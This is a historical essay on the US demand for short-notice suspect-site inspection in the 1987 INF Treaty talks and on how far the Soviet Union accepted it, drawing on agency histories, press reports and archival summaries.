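# The United States and anywhere-anytime inspection in the 1987 INF Treaty talks

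## Missiles, inspection and Soviet refusals before 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres (INF missiles). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it lapsed in August 2019, when the United States withdrew. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reference page *INF Treaty*, it was the first treaty to reduce nuclear arms instead of capping them. The treaty also let each country send inspectors into the other's missile bases and station them permanently outside one of the other's missile plants.

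Those inspectors could go only to places that the two governments had listed. In March 1987 American negotiators had asked for what is commonly called "anywhere-anytime inspection": visits on short notice to unlisted places where they suspected a violation, with no right of refusal for the host. Few people in 1987 expected the Soviets to agree, but Moscow moved towards accepting the demand. Washington then gave up much of it before the treaty was ready.

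### The missiles and the zero option

The SS-20 was a Soviet ballistic missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres and three warheads that could strike separate targets. A truck carried and launched it. The Soviet Union began to deploy it in 1977 and by January 1985 had at least 396 launchers in service, enough for 1,188 warheads, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), an internal history prepared for the Senate. NATO had nothing comparable in Europe until the end of 1983. Its governments worried that Moscow might come to see the American long-range arsenal as "decoupled" from Europe's defence and believe it could threaten Bonn or Paris without risking an American reply.

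In December 1979 NATO responded with its "dual-track" decision to negotiate for limits on the SS-20 while preparing to station 572 American missiles in Europe. Of these, 108 were Pershing IIs, all for West Germany. The other 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles for bases in Britain, Italy, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. Cruise missiles are small pilotless jets that fly low and relatively slowly. Missiles of both types carried a single warhead each.

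The missile that alarmed Moscow was the Pershing II, a mobile ballistic missile with a range of some 1,100 miles that could arrive very fast. The two sides disputed how fast. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) reports that the Soviet Union and Western peace movements spoke of five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts calculated fifteen to twenty. It attributes the difference to slower detection on the Soviet side, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. Gorbachev later wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed a pistol held to his country's head.

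Reagan announced the American negotiating position on 18 November 1981. Under the "zero option", both countries would give up all their longer-range INF missiles (those with ranges above 1,000 kilometres) worldwide, and the Soviet Union would accept limits on its shorter-range ones. The United States had not yet deployed Pershing II or cruise missiles in Europe, so Reagan was offering to cancel a planned deployment in return for the destruction of missiles already in the field. This imbalance contributed to later doubts about the motives behind the offer. Soviet negotiators refused it, walked out of the talks on 23 November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived, and returned in March 1985.

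### What satellites could and could not count

Earlier nuclear agreements between the two countries did not use inspectors. The SALT accords of the 1970s, which limited long-range missiles, relied on "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. This worked because a fixed concrete silo or a missile submarine is large, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. But the method also restricted what the parties could limit. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, noted in *The Verification Issue* that SALT counted launchers because nobody could verify the number of warheads without on-site inspection, which Moscow refused.

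This scheme does not work for truck-mounted missiles, which can leave their bases and be hidden from satellites in sheds. In 1983 the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency commissioned a study of the problem from a private research firm. In the resulting report, *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* (1983), Baker, Hart and Doherty dealt mainly with the shorter-range Soviet missiles but thought most of their reasoning also applied to the SS-20. They distinguished violations by location. The Soviet Union might keep surplus missiles at a declared site, meaning one it had listed as holding, making or servicing the limited weapons. It might keep them nearby and occasionally bring them in for repair, or it might run a hidden force that never used a declared site.

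Inspectors could see inside buildings at any time of year and in any weather, but Baker and colleagues regarded them as an addition to satellites, not a replacement. A team's findings apply only to the place it visits and the hours it spends there. The team also depends on the host to let it in, and a host with an illegal missile on site would very likely find a reason to delay the visit until the missile was gone. The whole case for a right to inspect undeclared places is that, if the treaty opened only declared sites, the United States would still depend entirely on its satellites everywhere else.

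### The types of inspection

The 1987 treaty eventually provided for several types of inspection, which are easiest to understand in the order they would apply to a missile.

In a *baseline inspection*, inspectors check the inventory that each side provides at the start. American teams had 60 days for this in the summer of 1988. According to the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, they carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, while Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections of American sites. In an *elimination inspection*, inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed. Joseph Harahan, historian of the American inspection agency, put one on the cover of *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993). It took place in May 1991 at the Kapustin Yar test range, where an American navy captain and a Soviet colonel signed the report on the last of 654 SS-20s.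 A *close-out inspection* comes afterwards to confirm that a site has stopped all work with the missiles. For example, a team walks through a base's empty garages after the last SS-20 has left.

In *short-notice inspections*, teams go back to current or former declared sites to check that nothing has returned. According to NTI, each side had a quota of 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The value of these inspections comes from surprise, and Baker and colleagues had suggested that a team should name its destination only on reaching the host country, which would give the site several hours less warning.

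Under *continuous portal monitoring*, inspectors live beside a factory instead of visiting it, and check what comes out of its gates day and night. The plant at Votkinsk in the Urals had assembled the banned SS-20 and also made the SS-25, a slightly larger intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The Americans wanted portal monitoring there because a banned missile could have left the factory inside the casing of a permitted one (The Moscow Times, 2012). In July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors moved to Votkinsk, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors moved to a former Pershing rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

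Unlike all of these, a *suspect-site inspection*, also called a challenge inspection, goes to a place that nobody has declared. The clearest early model comes from the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in the late 1970s. Under the terms that the American, British and Soviet negotiators worked out, if seismographs recorded a tremor on Soviet territory that could be an earthquake or a bomb, Washington could present its evidence and ask to send a team to the spot. Moscow could refuse, but it then had to offer a satisfactory explanation or the matter would go to the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues saw two drawbacks in this softer version. Leaders may hesitate to make a request that sounds like an accusation, and the argument over it gives a violator time to remove evidence. Taking away the right of refusal solves at least the second problem, but it also requires the host to admit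 inspectors whatever the site contains.

### Reciprocity

Each side in such a treaty gets the same rights, so a side that demands access must also grant it. Baker and colleagues therefore worked out how Soviet inspections would affect the Pershing units in West Germany. They concluded that maintenance, countdown training and troop movements would stop while inspectors were on the base, but that the loss of readiness over a year would be marginal. They also expected little loss of secrets, since the sensitive parts were out of sight inside the warheads and guidance systems, and anyone could already watch the alert sites from public footpaths along the fence.

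Pershing garrisons were an easy case, though. The same paper, which officials in Washington could have read more than three years before March 1987, also described an ideal inspection scheme that included the right to enter any facility capable of storing the missiles. It said American decision-makers were unlikely to accept that right. Soviet inspectors would be able to see sensitive technology and military operations, there were legal questions at home, and the NATO allies had their own concerns about Soviet officers on their soil. Inspections had to be more intrusive to be more useful, and a sufficiently intrusive scheme might be unacceptable to the United States regardless of the Soviet position.

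### Four decades of Soviet refusals

The Soviet record made the question seem academic. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control or inspect nearly all atomic activity in every country. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections and the absence of a veto, and insisted that the Americans give up their bombs before anyone discussed control.

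The espionage argument against inspection took its familiar form in the test-ban talks around 1960. In 1961 American officials wanted up to 20 inspections a year of suspicious tremors, and 19 manned monitoring stations on Soviet territory. Soviet negotiators replied that large quotas would give foreign spies an opportunity, and that requesting an inspection amounted to an accusation of cheating. They offered three a year. By January 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the talks stalled. Baker and colleagues caution against overstating the importance of the gap between three and seven, because the two sides had also failed to agree on who would inspect, how, and over how large an area. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, and provided for no inspections.

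The Soviet argument was self-serving but had some merit. Inspectors see things unrelated to the treaty, and the Soviet Union had more to lose from this because it kept so much secret. American governments understood this. Baker and colleagues interpret many early inspection proposals as partly an attempt to offset the advantage Moscow gained from its secrecy.

A refusal could also benefit the side that made the proposal. In the first SALT talks, around 1970, the Nixon administration was under pressure at home to propose a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, a technology in which the United States led. It proposed a ban tied to on-site inspection, including of Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites. Soviet negotiators rejected this outright, saying both sides had entered the talks on the understanding that satellites would be enough for verification. Baker and colleagues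 concede that the White House's motives are open to interpretation, but they are firmer that the effect was to relieve the domestic pressure with little risk of the administration being held to its offer.

Moscow did make small concessions. In the mid-1970s it agreed to let Americans witness certain peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for large engineering projects, though only at places and times it chose, and the text used the word "observers" rather than "inspectors". Baker and colleagues doubted that Moscow ever meant to carry out these explosions. The test-ban terms of the late 1970s went further, but those talks ended without a treaty. In 1983 Soviet spokesmen were again speaking favorably of on-site checks, which Baker and colleagues attributed partly to a wish to avoid seeming obstructive.

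In 1986, the Soviet position in the negotiations still differed from Soviet public statements. In February, the United States proposed an outline of verification measures for INF missiles, including on-site inspection, and the Soviet delegation in Geneva called it premature. In June, the delegation rejected a separate working group on verification, saying the subject could wait until the two sides had agreed on reductions.

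The Soviet Union made its first real concession on inspection in another forum. In September 1986, at Stockholm, 35 states including the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit inspectors to large military exercises. According to Harahan, a state could send a four-person team of officers on a challenge inspection, and the host had no right of refusal. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1987, and the participants made five such inspections in the first year, one of them American. The Soviet Union had accepted the principle of inspection on its own territory, which it had resisted since 1946, but it was not risking much, because officers who watch troops manoeuvre in open country learn far less than officers inside a missile plant.

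### The Reykjavik formula

Gorbachev was by then telling Reagan much the same in private. In a 1986 meeting record published by the National Security Archive, Reagan says that Gorbachev's latest letter called verification no longer a problem, and that he takes this as a promise to be constructive.

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in principle that each side would keep 100 warheads on longer-range INF missiles and station none of them in Europe. The Soviet share, equal to 33 SS-20s, would stay in Asia and the American share on American territory. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the two leaders also accepted some general principles of verification. The parties would exchange full data on their missiles before and after the reductions, and each would observe on site as the other destroyed its surplus. Effective monitoring,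 including on-site inspection, would cover the remaining missiles and their associated facilities.

None of this took effect at once, because Gorbachev made it conditional on limits to Reagan's missile-defence programme and did not drop the condition until 28 February 1987. In December 1986, Soviet negotiators refused to discuss the details of verification, even how Americans would watch the missiles being destroyed. The formula also left in place the hardest case to verify. Because each side would keep 100 warheads, it would still run bases, depots and repair shops for missiles of this class, and an illegal SS-20 would look exactly like a legal one. The principles covered facilities associated with the remaining missiles but did not settle whether inspectors could go anywhere else.

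## The American inspection proposal of March 1987

The United States presented its terms in two parts. The first was a draft treaty, which American negotiators submitted in Geneva on 4 March 1987, four days after Gorbachev stopped making an INF treaty conditional on limits to missile defence. Work on the draft had begun earlier. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the NATO allies had seen an outline on 6 February. The draft put the Reykjavik formula of 100 warheads a side into treaty language. It also gave the United States the right to match the Soviet Union in shorter-range missiles and committed both countries to a detailed system of verification.

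The verification provisions followed on Thursday 12 March. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* attributed the delay to objections from allied governments, particularly West Germany, whose bases Soviet inspectors would be entitled to visit. On Monday 9 March, officials from the five countries that had American missiles or expected them came to the State Department. The newspaper's *U.S. Proposes Permanent Monitoring of Missile Sites* quoted Kenneth Adelman, director of the arms control agency, as saying afterwards that they were "all aboard". An American interagency group then settled the final text over the next three days.

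Charles Redman, the State Department spokesman, announced the proposal's contents in more detail than either side usually gave about a position still under negotiation. He explained that the Soviets already had the text and that public interest in it was high.

### What the provisions required

Each side would first disclose the number, location, appearance and range of all its INF missiles. The United States had never seen an SS-20, according to the Los Angeles Times. Inspectors would visit the missile sites to confirm the numbers, and both governments would then update the data as they destroyed, moved or modified missiles.

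The treaty would also name the areas and facilities where the missiles could be, from the factory to the launch site. A missile or missile part found anywhere else would be a violation in itself. This would make a breach much easier to prove, because the United States could show that one SS-20 was in the wrong place without knowing how many the Soviet Union had in total. Washington wanted the Soviet Union to keep all its remaining missiles at a single base near Novosibirsk in Siberia.

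Inspectors would watch the reductions, which at the time were to remove 268 American missiles in Western Europe and 243 Soviet missiles aimed at the region over five years. The American text allowed "conversion" as well as destruction, so a side could rebuild a banned missile as a permitted one. The Pershing II, for example, could become a shorter-range Pershing IB. The Soviet Union disliked this option, which would also have required inspectors to confirm that nobody could easily turn the missile back.

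The proposal also covered test flights. A missile under test broadcasts engineering measurements to its makers, and foreign listening stations can use the signal to learn about its performance. American officials said the Soviets encoded more than 90% of these broadcasts. The proposal would have required both sides to transmit the measurements openly, and barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and listening posts or hiding things from them.

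The most publicized provision was a "permanent presence" at key installations. NZPA-Reuter reported in *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact* that Redman would not tell reporters whether this meant people or instruments, and that he left the matter to the negotiators. Other officials privately told the Los Angeles Times that each side would post about 200 people at six to 14 facilities on the other's territory, where the missiles were made, assembled, stored, maintained or deployed. American monitors would also have lived beside the remaining Soviet missiles in Asia, and Soviet monitors beside the remaining American missiles, possibly in Alaska. The treaty as signed allowed 30 people at one factory on each side.

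Finally, inspectors could make short-notice visits. Most would be to declared sites, but the same paragraph of the proposal also provided for short-notice inspections of suspect sites.

### The slogan and the wording

"Anywhere-anytime" suggests a right to enter any building in the other country at any hour. Staff at the arms control agency were putting "anywhere, anytime" in quotation marks by early 1988, and the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) still uses a close variant, "any time and place", for the March proposal.

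An administration official confirmed in March that the host could not refuse an inspection, telling the Los Angeles Times that visits to suspect facilities would take place "on demand". Two press reports that month differed on where inspectors could go. One said they could visit other nuclear facilities if questions arose about compliance, while the other said that even CIA headquarters was in principle open to them.

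The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes a narrower American proposal, as it stood on 1 June 1987, when the two delegations combined their drafts into a joint text with the disagreements in brackets. By then the United States was calling for mandatory inspections, subject to a quota, of facilities that the two governments owned or operated and where longer-range INF missiles might be. The right to inspect would apply in the two countries and in the European countries that hosted American missiles.

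A government with a fixed quota of visits cannot search a country the size of the Soviet Union. It has to learn from satellites or spies where to look, and each wrong guess uses up a visit. The condition that missiles might be located at the site also rules out any place that could not hold one.

The restriction to facilities "owned or operated" by the parties would have heavily favoured the United States, because the Soviet state owned its country's factories, whereas private companies owned many American missile plants. Read literally, the wording opened Soviet industry in general to inspection but excluded any privately owned and operated American plant that Washington had not declared. The Soviet draft of April 1987 did mention private plants, and the agency listed this among the few points on which the Soviet text appeared more intrusive than the American one.

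The text of 12 March may not have contained the same limits. Elsewhere in its history the agency describes the original proposal as covering any site in either country where the missiles could be, and says officials later weighed the effect on privately owned property. Maynard Glitman, the chief American INF negotiator, also recalled a broad proposal in *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. He said Colonel Robert Linhard, who handled the treaty on the National Security Council staff, had warned that the American proposal had reached the point where the Soviets could demand to see a Kellogg's cereal factory, in case someone was building something there, and the United States would have to let them in. Linhard called this the "Fruit Loops problem". A cereal factory is private property, so either Linhard was exaggerating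 or the proposal was at some stage wider than the wording of June.

Much of what the proposal would mean in practice was still undecided, because the rules for conducting a visit belonged in a separate inspection protocol, which the Americans did not present in draft until 14 September. The sources agree that the host could not refuse an inspection and that the right to inspect extended beyond declared sites. The quota is well documented for June and was probably part of the March proposal too.

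### Why 100 warheads needed more inspection than none

The reach of the proposal makes more sense in light of the treaty it was meant to police. The draft set a limit, not a ban, and the only way to check a limit is to count:

missiles held now = missiles declared at the start + missiles built since − missiles destroyed since

An inspecting government has to know every term on the right-hand side. It needs the data exchange and the first round of visits to establish the declared stock, and witnesses to confirm the destruction. It also needs monitors at the factory to count new missiles, because a side that keeps some missiles has to be free to replace and test them. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency confirms that neither production nor test flights could be banned as long as both sides expected to keep some of the missiles. American officials explained in August, in the Los Angeles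 Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, that the permanent monitors were there to follow weapons from the factory to the field.

Even a perfect count at the declared sites would miss a hidden force, which would be easier to conceal under a limit than under a total ban. Suppose the Soviet Union kept its permitted 33 SS-20s and hid 20 more. The hidden missiles could use the same spare parts and trained crews as the legal ones, and test flights of the legal missiles would show whether the hidden ones were likely to work. An American analyst who saw signs of any of this activity could not tell which force it served, whereas under a total ban all of it would be evidence of a violation.

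A ban would therefore have made the permanent monitors largely unnecessary, at least at plants that made only the banned missiles. It would have done less to reduce the need for visits to suspect sites, because under either kind of treaty a country could hide a missile it never declared or tested.

In Moscow in April, and again in Geneva in the following weeks, American negotiators told the Soviets that verification would be simpler if Moscow gave up its last 100 warheads and accepted a ban instead of a limit. They made this argument well before they had retreated on inspection. Reagan said in a statement of 27 March, published by the Reagan Library (1987), that the ultimate objective was still the complete elimination of the longer-range missiles. The inspection package may also have served that objective, by making a small remaining force burdensome to inspect and so weakening the case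 for keeping one. No American official is on record as having designed the package for this reason, but this purpose fits the way the delegation used the package.

### What officials expected

Gorbachev had endorsed the principle of on-site inspection and had reportedly told American visitors that his own proposals might be "more demanding" than theirs, but the Los Angeles Times found few American officials who believed that the Kremlin would accept the package in full. Redman declined to predict whether it would. In the spring, Time's *Now Super Zero* recalled that before George Shultz, the secretary of state, went to Moscow in April, American insistence on strict verification had looked like a possible obstacle to any treaty. Some outside experts had feared this and doubted that such a treaty needed such intrusive measures. The Soviets surprised the Americans when they did move towards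 the American terms, according to the National Security Archive.

None of this shows that the offer was insincere. Negotiators commonly open with more than they expect to get, and an official who doubts that the other side will accept every detail may still hope it accepts most of them.

Officials had also considered what would happen if the Soviets accepted. Asked about a Soviet demand to inspect CIA headquarters, the official who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the United States would demand to visit the headquarters of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. He expected "mutual restraint". The United States would answer a frivolous Soviet inspection with an intelligence-gathering mission of its own, and he did not think the Soviets would start such an exchange because they had more to lose from it.

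This answer is reasonable for CIA headquarters, where nobody expected to find a missile. It is less convincing for a secret aircraft plant or a weapons laboratory, where an inspector might have a plausible reason to look. Restraint would also weaken the right to inspect, because if each side avoided the other's most sensitive sites for fear of retaliation, those sites would be the safest places to hide a missile.

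The administration had also made the offer without settling whether existing law allowed it to carry it out. Dale Bumpers, a Democratic senator from Arkansas, said Congress would have to pass new legislation before Soviet inspectors could enter private American facilities. Pentagon officials doubted that, and Redman said it was too early to tell.

### Whether anyone wanted a refusal

At the end of August, as Washington was easing its demands, Time reported that some hard-liners had seen the inspection demand as a way to force the Soviets to reject an agreement. An American participant in the talks went further in The Foreign Service Journal in 2012. He recalled that substantial elements of the Reagan administration did not want any agreement that could be obtained, and so argued for "deliberately unrealistic" positions, including anywhere-anytime inspection.

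These two accounts deserve some weight, since one is close to the events and the other comes from a participant. But neither names an official who held this view or cites a document. The participant was writing 25 years later, and by his own account his delegation's hardest negotiations were often with Washington. People in that position tend to suspect, sometimes correctly, that their opponents at home are acting in bad faith.

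Declassified papers support the view that the Defense Department resisted parts of the emerging treaty, but they do not confirm the specific charge. Summaries by the National Security Archive show that when NATO accepted in June that the shorter-range missiles should be eliminated too, the department proposed converting Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles and giving them to West Germany. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, later argued for keeping some INF missiles with non-nuclear warheads, and Reagan overruled him. But both disputes were about which missiles to keep, and they do not show why anyone supported the inspection proposal.

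Glitman attributed the proposal to a "nightmare, dream" cycle rather than a plot. He and his colleagues would imagine a way for the Soviets to cheat, devise an inspection to catch it, and then realize how the Soviets could get around it. They could not bring themselves to decide that what they had was good enough. The official aims encouraged this. The objectives Redman had listed for the package included "quick and unambiguous detection of any violations", which gave the team no obvious point at which to stop.

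Other evidence also suggests that the demand was sincere. The 1983 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency was serious work, and Baker and colleagues wrote it with continuing guidance from members of the Consolidated Verification Group, who attended briefings and two working sessions on inspection. Before he became president, Reagan had attacked the 1979 SALT II treaty for weak verification, and Time called strict verification an article of faith among conservatives. The Heritage Foundation presented the combination of satellites and inspectors as the current American requirement in its own right. Conservatives who distrusted Moscow could want the inspections even if they also hoped that Moscow would refuse them.

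Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, told Time that nobody had thought seriously about how the United States would be affected if Soviet inspectors used these rights. The 1983 study, the senator's objection and the answer about the KGB show that some people had, but his remark probably describes the final drafting fairly well. Officials who wanted to close every loophole and officials who wanted no treaty could support the same text, and as long as both groups doubted that Moscow would accept it, neither had much reason to ask for less.

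## How far Moscow accepted the American demands

The Soviet Union responded piecemeal to the American inspection package between March and August 1987. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, spoke of inspections stricter than those Washington had proposed, but their negotiators in Geneva offered much less in writing. The treaty drafts indicate that Moscow accepted less of the American demand than historians who rely on the leaders' statements have concluded.

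### From the February statement to the Moscow talks

On 28 February, Gorbachev separated INF missiles from the dispute over missile defence. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, this was at least the fourth time Moscow had linked or unlinked the two subjects. His timing had a lot to do with American politics. Three days earlier, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued in a memorandum to him that the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and that Moscow needed a major initiative if it wanted any arms agreement before Reagan's term ended (National Security Archive, 2019). Gorbachev's larger aim was a treaty in 1988 that would halve both sides' long-range nuclear weapons, so he had reason to finish the INF treaty quickly and to be generous about inspection if that helped.

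The Soviet delegation was slow to move on inspection. After the Americans presented their terms on 12 March, it agreed to discuss verification in parallel with the rest of the treaty, though it had refused a separate working group the previous June. The Soviet negotiators asked many questions about the American draft but disclosed almost nothing about their own position before the round ended on 26 March.

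Gorbachev gave the first details in a speech in Prague on 10 April. The Soviet ambassador to the United Nations circulated the text in *Letter dated 15 April 1987 from the Permanent Representative* (Belonogov, 1987). Gorbachev promised to press for the strictest possible verification. He proposed that inspectors see the missiles and launchers that remained after the reductions and visit test ranges, missile factories and training centres. He also wanted each side to open its military bases in third countries. The list was long by Soviet standards, but every place on it was obviously connected with missiles or troops, and he did not mention suspect sites.

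Shultz met Gorbachev in Moscow on 14 April and raised his concerns about verification. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev responded by offering a more comprehensive system than the United States was prepared to accept. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that evening records the Soviet foreign minister, Shevardnadze, saying that the Prague speech appeared to agree with the American proposals, so there should be "no particular problem on verification". Shultz said only that Gorbachev had promised a response to the detailed American terms. When Shultz listed what he thought the two sides had settled, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, interrupted to say that they had not agreed on all of it.

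### The Soviet draft of 27 April

The Soviet delegation presented the promised response, a complete draft treaty, in Geneva on 27 April. It followed the structure of the American draft and included most of the American verification measures in some form. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the two exceptions were suspect-site inspections and baseline inspections.

The second omission was serious because, although Moscow was willing to exchange data on its missiles, the Americans would have had to take the opening figures on trust, and they were very unsure what those figures should be. The Soviet Union had 441 SS-20 launchers. American defence intelligence believed there were two or three missiles for each, which implies a total of about 880 to 1,320. The CIA disputed how many extra missiles there were.

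Even so, American officials were pleasantly surprised. A Pentagon official usually sceptical of Soviet moves told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviet A-Arms Verification Idea Seems Near U.S. Views*) that it was "remarkable" how far the Soviets had adopted American concepts. But he also said that they had ignored the proposals for suspect-site inspection and for continuous monitoring of missile factories. The agency does not list factory monitoring among the omissions, probably because the draft let inspectors visit factories but not live beside them.

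In a few places the Soviet draft went further than the American one. It made inspection of training sites and test ranges mandatory, and it covered American military bases in third countries. It also covered private factories, not just those that a government owned or had under contract. Moscow would have given up little by these additions, because the Soviet Union had no private missile plants to open and the United States had far more bases abroad. The American wording on government-owned facilities favored the United States, so both governments were offering equal rights on terms that exposed the other side more.

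Adelman told the newspaper that even if Moscow agreed to every detailed American provision, the administration would be only 50% to 60% confident that the Soviets were not cheating. He admitted that the Senate might balk at a treaty with that much uncertainty. He said he would be somewhat more confident if the Soviets gave up all the missiles.

### What Soviet negotiators offered in Geneva

In the two delegations' joint text of 1 June, the American contributions on verification included several treaty articles, a draft memorandum on data and a protocol on destroying the missiles. The Soviets contributed a single article on the basic elements and some separate paragraphs. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calls the Soviet position "sketchy" and reports that the Soviet delegation could not explain key parts of it.

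The Soviet language was moving towards the American position on baseline inspection, which was closing one of the two gaps in the April draft, and it was close on observing the destruction of missiles. The two sides still disagreed over numbers. Moscow proposed one quota to cover every kind of inspection at declared sites. The Americans wanted a separate quota for each kind, with no quota for baseline inspections or for observing destruction. Under the Soviet scheme, a team sent to count missiles at the start would have used up a visit that the Americans might later have needed for a surprise return.

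On suspect sites, the agency says, the two sides "differed radically". The United States proposed mandatory visits within a quota. The Soviet delegation instead asked for access to American military bases in every third country, including countries that had never held INF missiles. It also wanted access to any site within the deployment areas of the five European host countries, whoever owned it. Under this proposal, a Soviet team could have asked to enter a private warehouse near a cruise-missile base in England.

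This was a kind of suspect-site right, because it covered undeclared places, but it applied to the territory of America's allies. A reciprocal right would have let the Americans inspect sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia at most, where the Soviet Union had stationed shorter-range missiles, but not undeclared sites in the Soviet Union itself. Soviet spokesmen nevertheless claimed publicly that their approach was more intrusive than the American one, because it would open any American military base or manufacturing plant anywhere.

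The Soviet delegation set out a fuller verification position between 16 June and 2 July. The agency credits this with speeding up the talks but does not describe the terms. In April, Shultz had told Shevardnadze that the United States owed Moscow an answer on shorter-range missiles. That answer, a proposal to eliminate them worldwide, also reached Geneva on 16 June.

The other change was in the Soviet military leadership. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Gorbachev conceded in April, without his military leaders' consent, that the treaty would cover the Oka, a new Soviet missile tested only to 400 kilometres. Marshal Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, called the decision a "state crime". In late May a West German amateur pilot landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the failure of the air defences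 to replace Sokolov with the more loyal Dmitry Yazov. The verification details followed within about three weeks. No document shows that Sokolov had been holding them back, but Gorbachev was in dispute with his generals over missiles and had reason to wait before telling them which bases foreigners would enter.

### Double global zero

Under the "double global zero" formula, both countries would scrap all their longer-range and shorter-range INF missiles worldwide. The Soviet Union would lose the 33 SS-20s that the Reykjavik formula let it keep in Asia.

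On 17 June General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet defence ministry had lunch with Glitman in Geneva and offered to take back to Moscow a plan for double global zero if the United States would destroy its missiles instead of converting them into other types. Glitman consulted Washington and sent an encouraging but unofficial reply. Gorbachev presented the decision to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 9 July. He announced it on 22 July in an interview with the Indonesian newspaper *Merdeka*, and his negotiators confirmed it in Geneva the next day. The Soviet Union made the larger concession. According to the National Security Archive, it eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, while the United States destroyed 846.

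The Archive dates the offer earlier, to 14 April. According to its summary of that day's meeting, Gorbachev agreed to double global zero for the first time, and Shultz failed to grasp what he had heard. If Gorbachev did agree, his government does not seem to have acted on it. That evening Shevardnadze reaffirmed the limit of 100 warheads a side, while Shultz recommended zero. Two days later Shevardnadze complained to the Politburo that the Americans wanted to keep their 100 and opposed a global zero. The Soviet draft of 27 April also kept the limit of 100.

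Moscow attached conditions when it made its biggest concession on missiles in July. It wanted the United States to give up conversion, which Washington did within a week, and to eliminate the American-controlled warheads on West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. It also wanted a ban on new types of missile, equal percentage cuts by both sides during the reductions, and changes to the verification procedures. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency does not specify the verification changes, but the request shows that Moscow was still seeking to revise the inspection terms. Moscow could cite Shultz in support, as he had told Shevardnadze in April that inspection would be complicated and expensive if any missiles remained.

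### Shevardnadze's visit to Geneva in August

Shevardnadze flew to Geneva in early August. He told reporters at the airport that the two sides had "almost" worked out the missile treaty and that he had brought new proposals to help remove the "almost", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Pact Nearly Ready*. *Acta definitiva de la 428a. sesión plenaria* (1987) records his appearance on 6 August at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum whose main business was a treaty banning chemical weapons.

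For the chemical weapons treaty, Shevardnadze accepted mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal. This is probably the best evidence that Soviet leaders were prepared to live with the principle behind the American demand, but it did not change the INF text.

### Whether this amounted to acceptance

In the National Security Archive's account, which is generous to Moscow, the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting their "any time and place" proposal and were willing to go beyond it. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet attitude to verification became a symbol of growing trust between the two countries.

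Savranskaya and Blanton, who have edited several of the Archive's document collections, repeat its statement almost word for word, so the two accounts should not count as independent evidence. They add that in late March the Soviets announced proposals that "basically" introduced the anytime-anywhere principle and went well beyond what Washington would accept. They cite no document for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the Soviet delegation's disclosing almost nothing that month and with a draft treaty in April that left out suspect sites. Their chronology is unreliable on at least one other point, since they place the West German decision to give up the Pershing IAs before 9 July, but Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced it on 26 August.

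The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was not neutral either. Its staff wrote their history in early 1988 for a Senate committee considering the treaty, after the United States had dropped its demand for suspect-site inspection. Senators might well have asked why the administration gave up something Moscow had already granted, and stressing Soviet vagueness would have made that question easier to answer. But the agency's account of what the April draft left out matches what the Pentagon official told reporters within days of receiving it, when the administration had no change of position to defend.

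The agency's description of the later talks is also evidence that Moscow had not fully accepted the American demands. After the Americans presented their inspection protocol in September, Soviet negotiators at first resisted the idea of short notice. They said the host needed enough time after a request to arrange transport and prepare the site. They also initially assumed that inspectors would only count the missiles the host showed them. They eventually gave way on both points, but a government that had already agreed to visits anywhere at any time would have had no reason to raise them. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shevardnadze still listed inspections of the initial data and of missile destruction among the problems for the experts to solve at a later meeting with Shultz.

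The two accounts are easier to reconcile if one describes the Soviet leaders' position and the other describes progress in the negotiations. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had accepted intrusive inspection in principle and may have been willing to accept all of it, but their negotiators had put only part of it into treaty language when Washington revised its position in late August.

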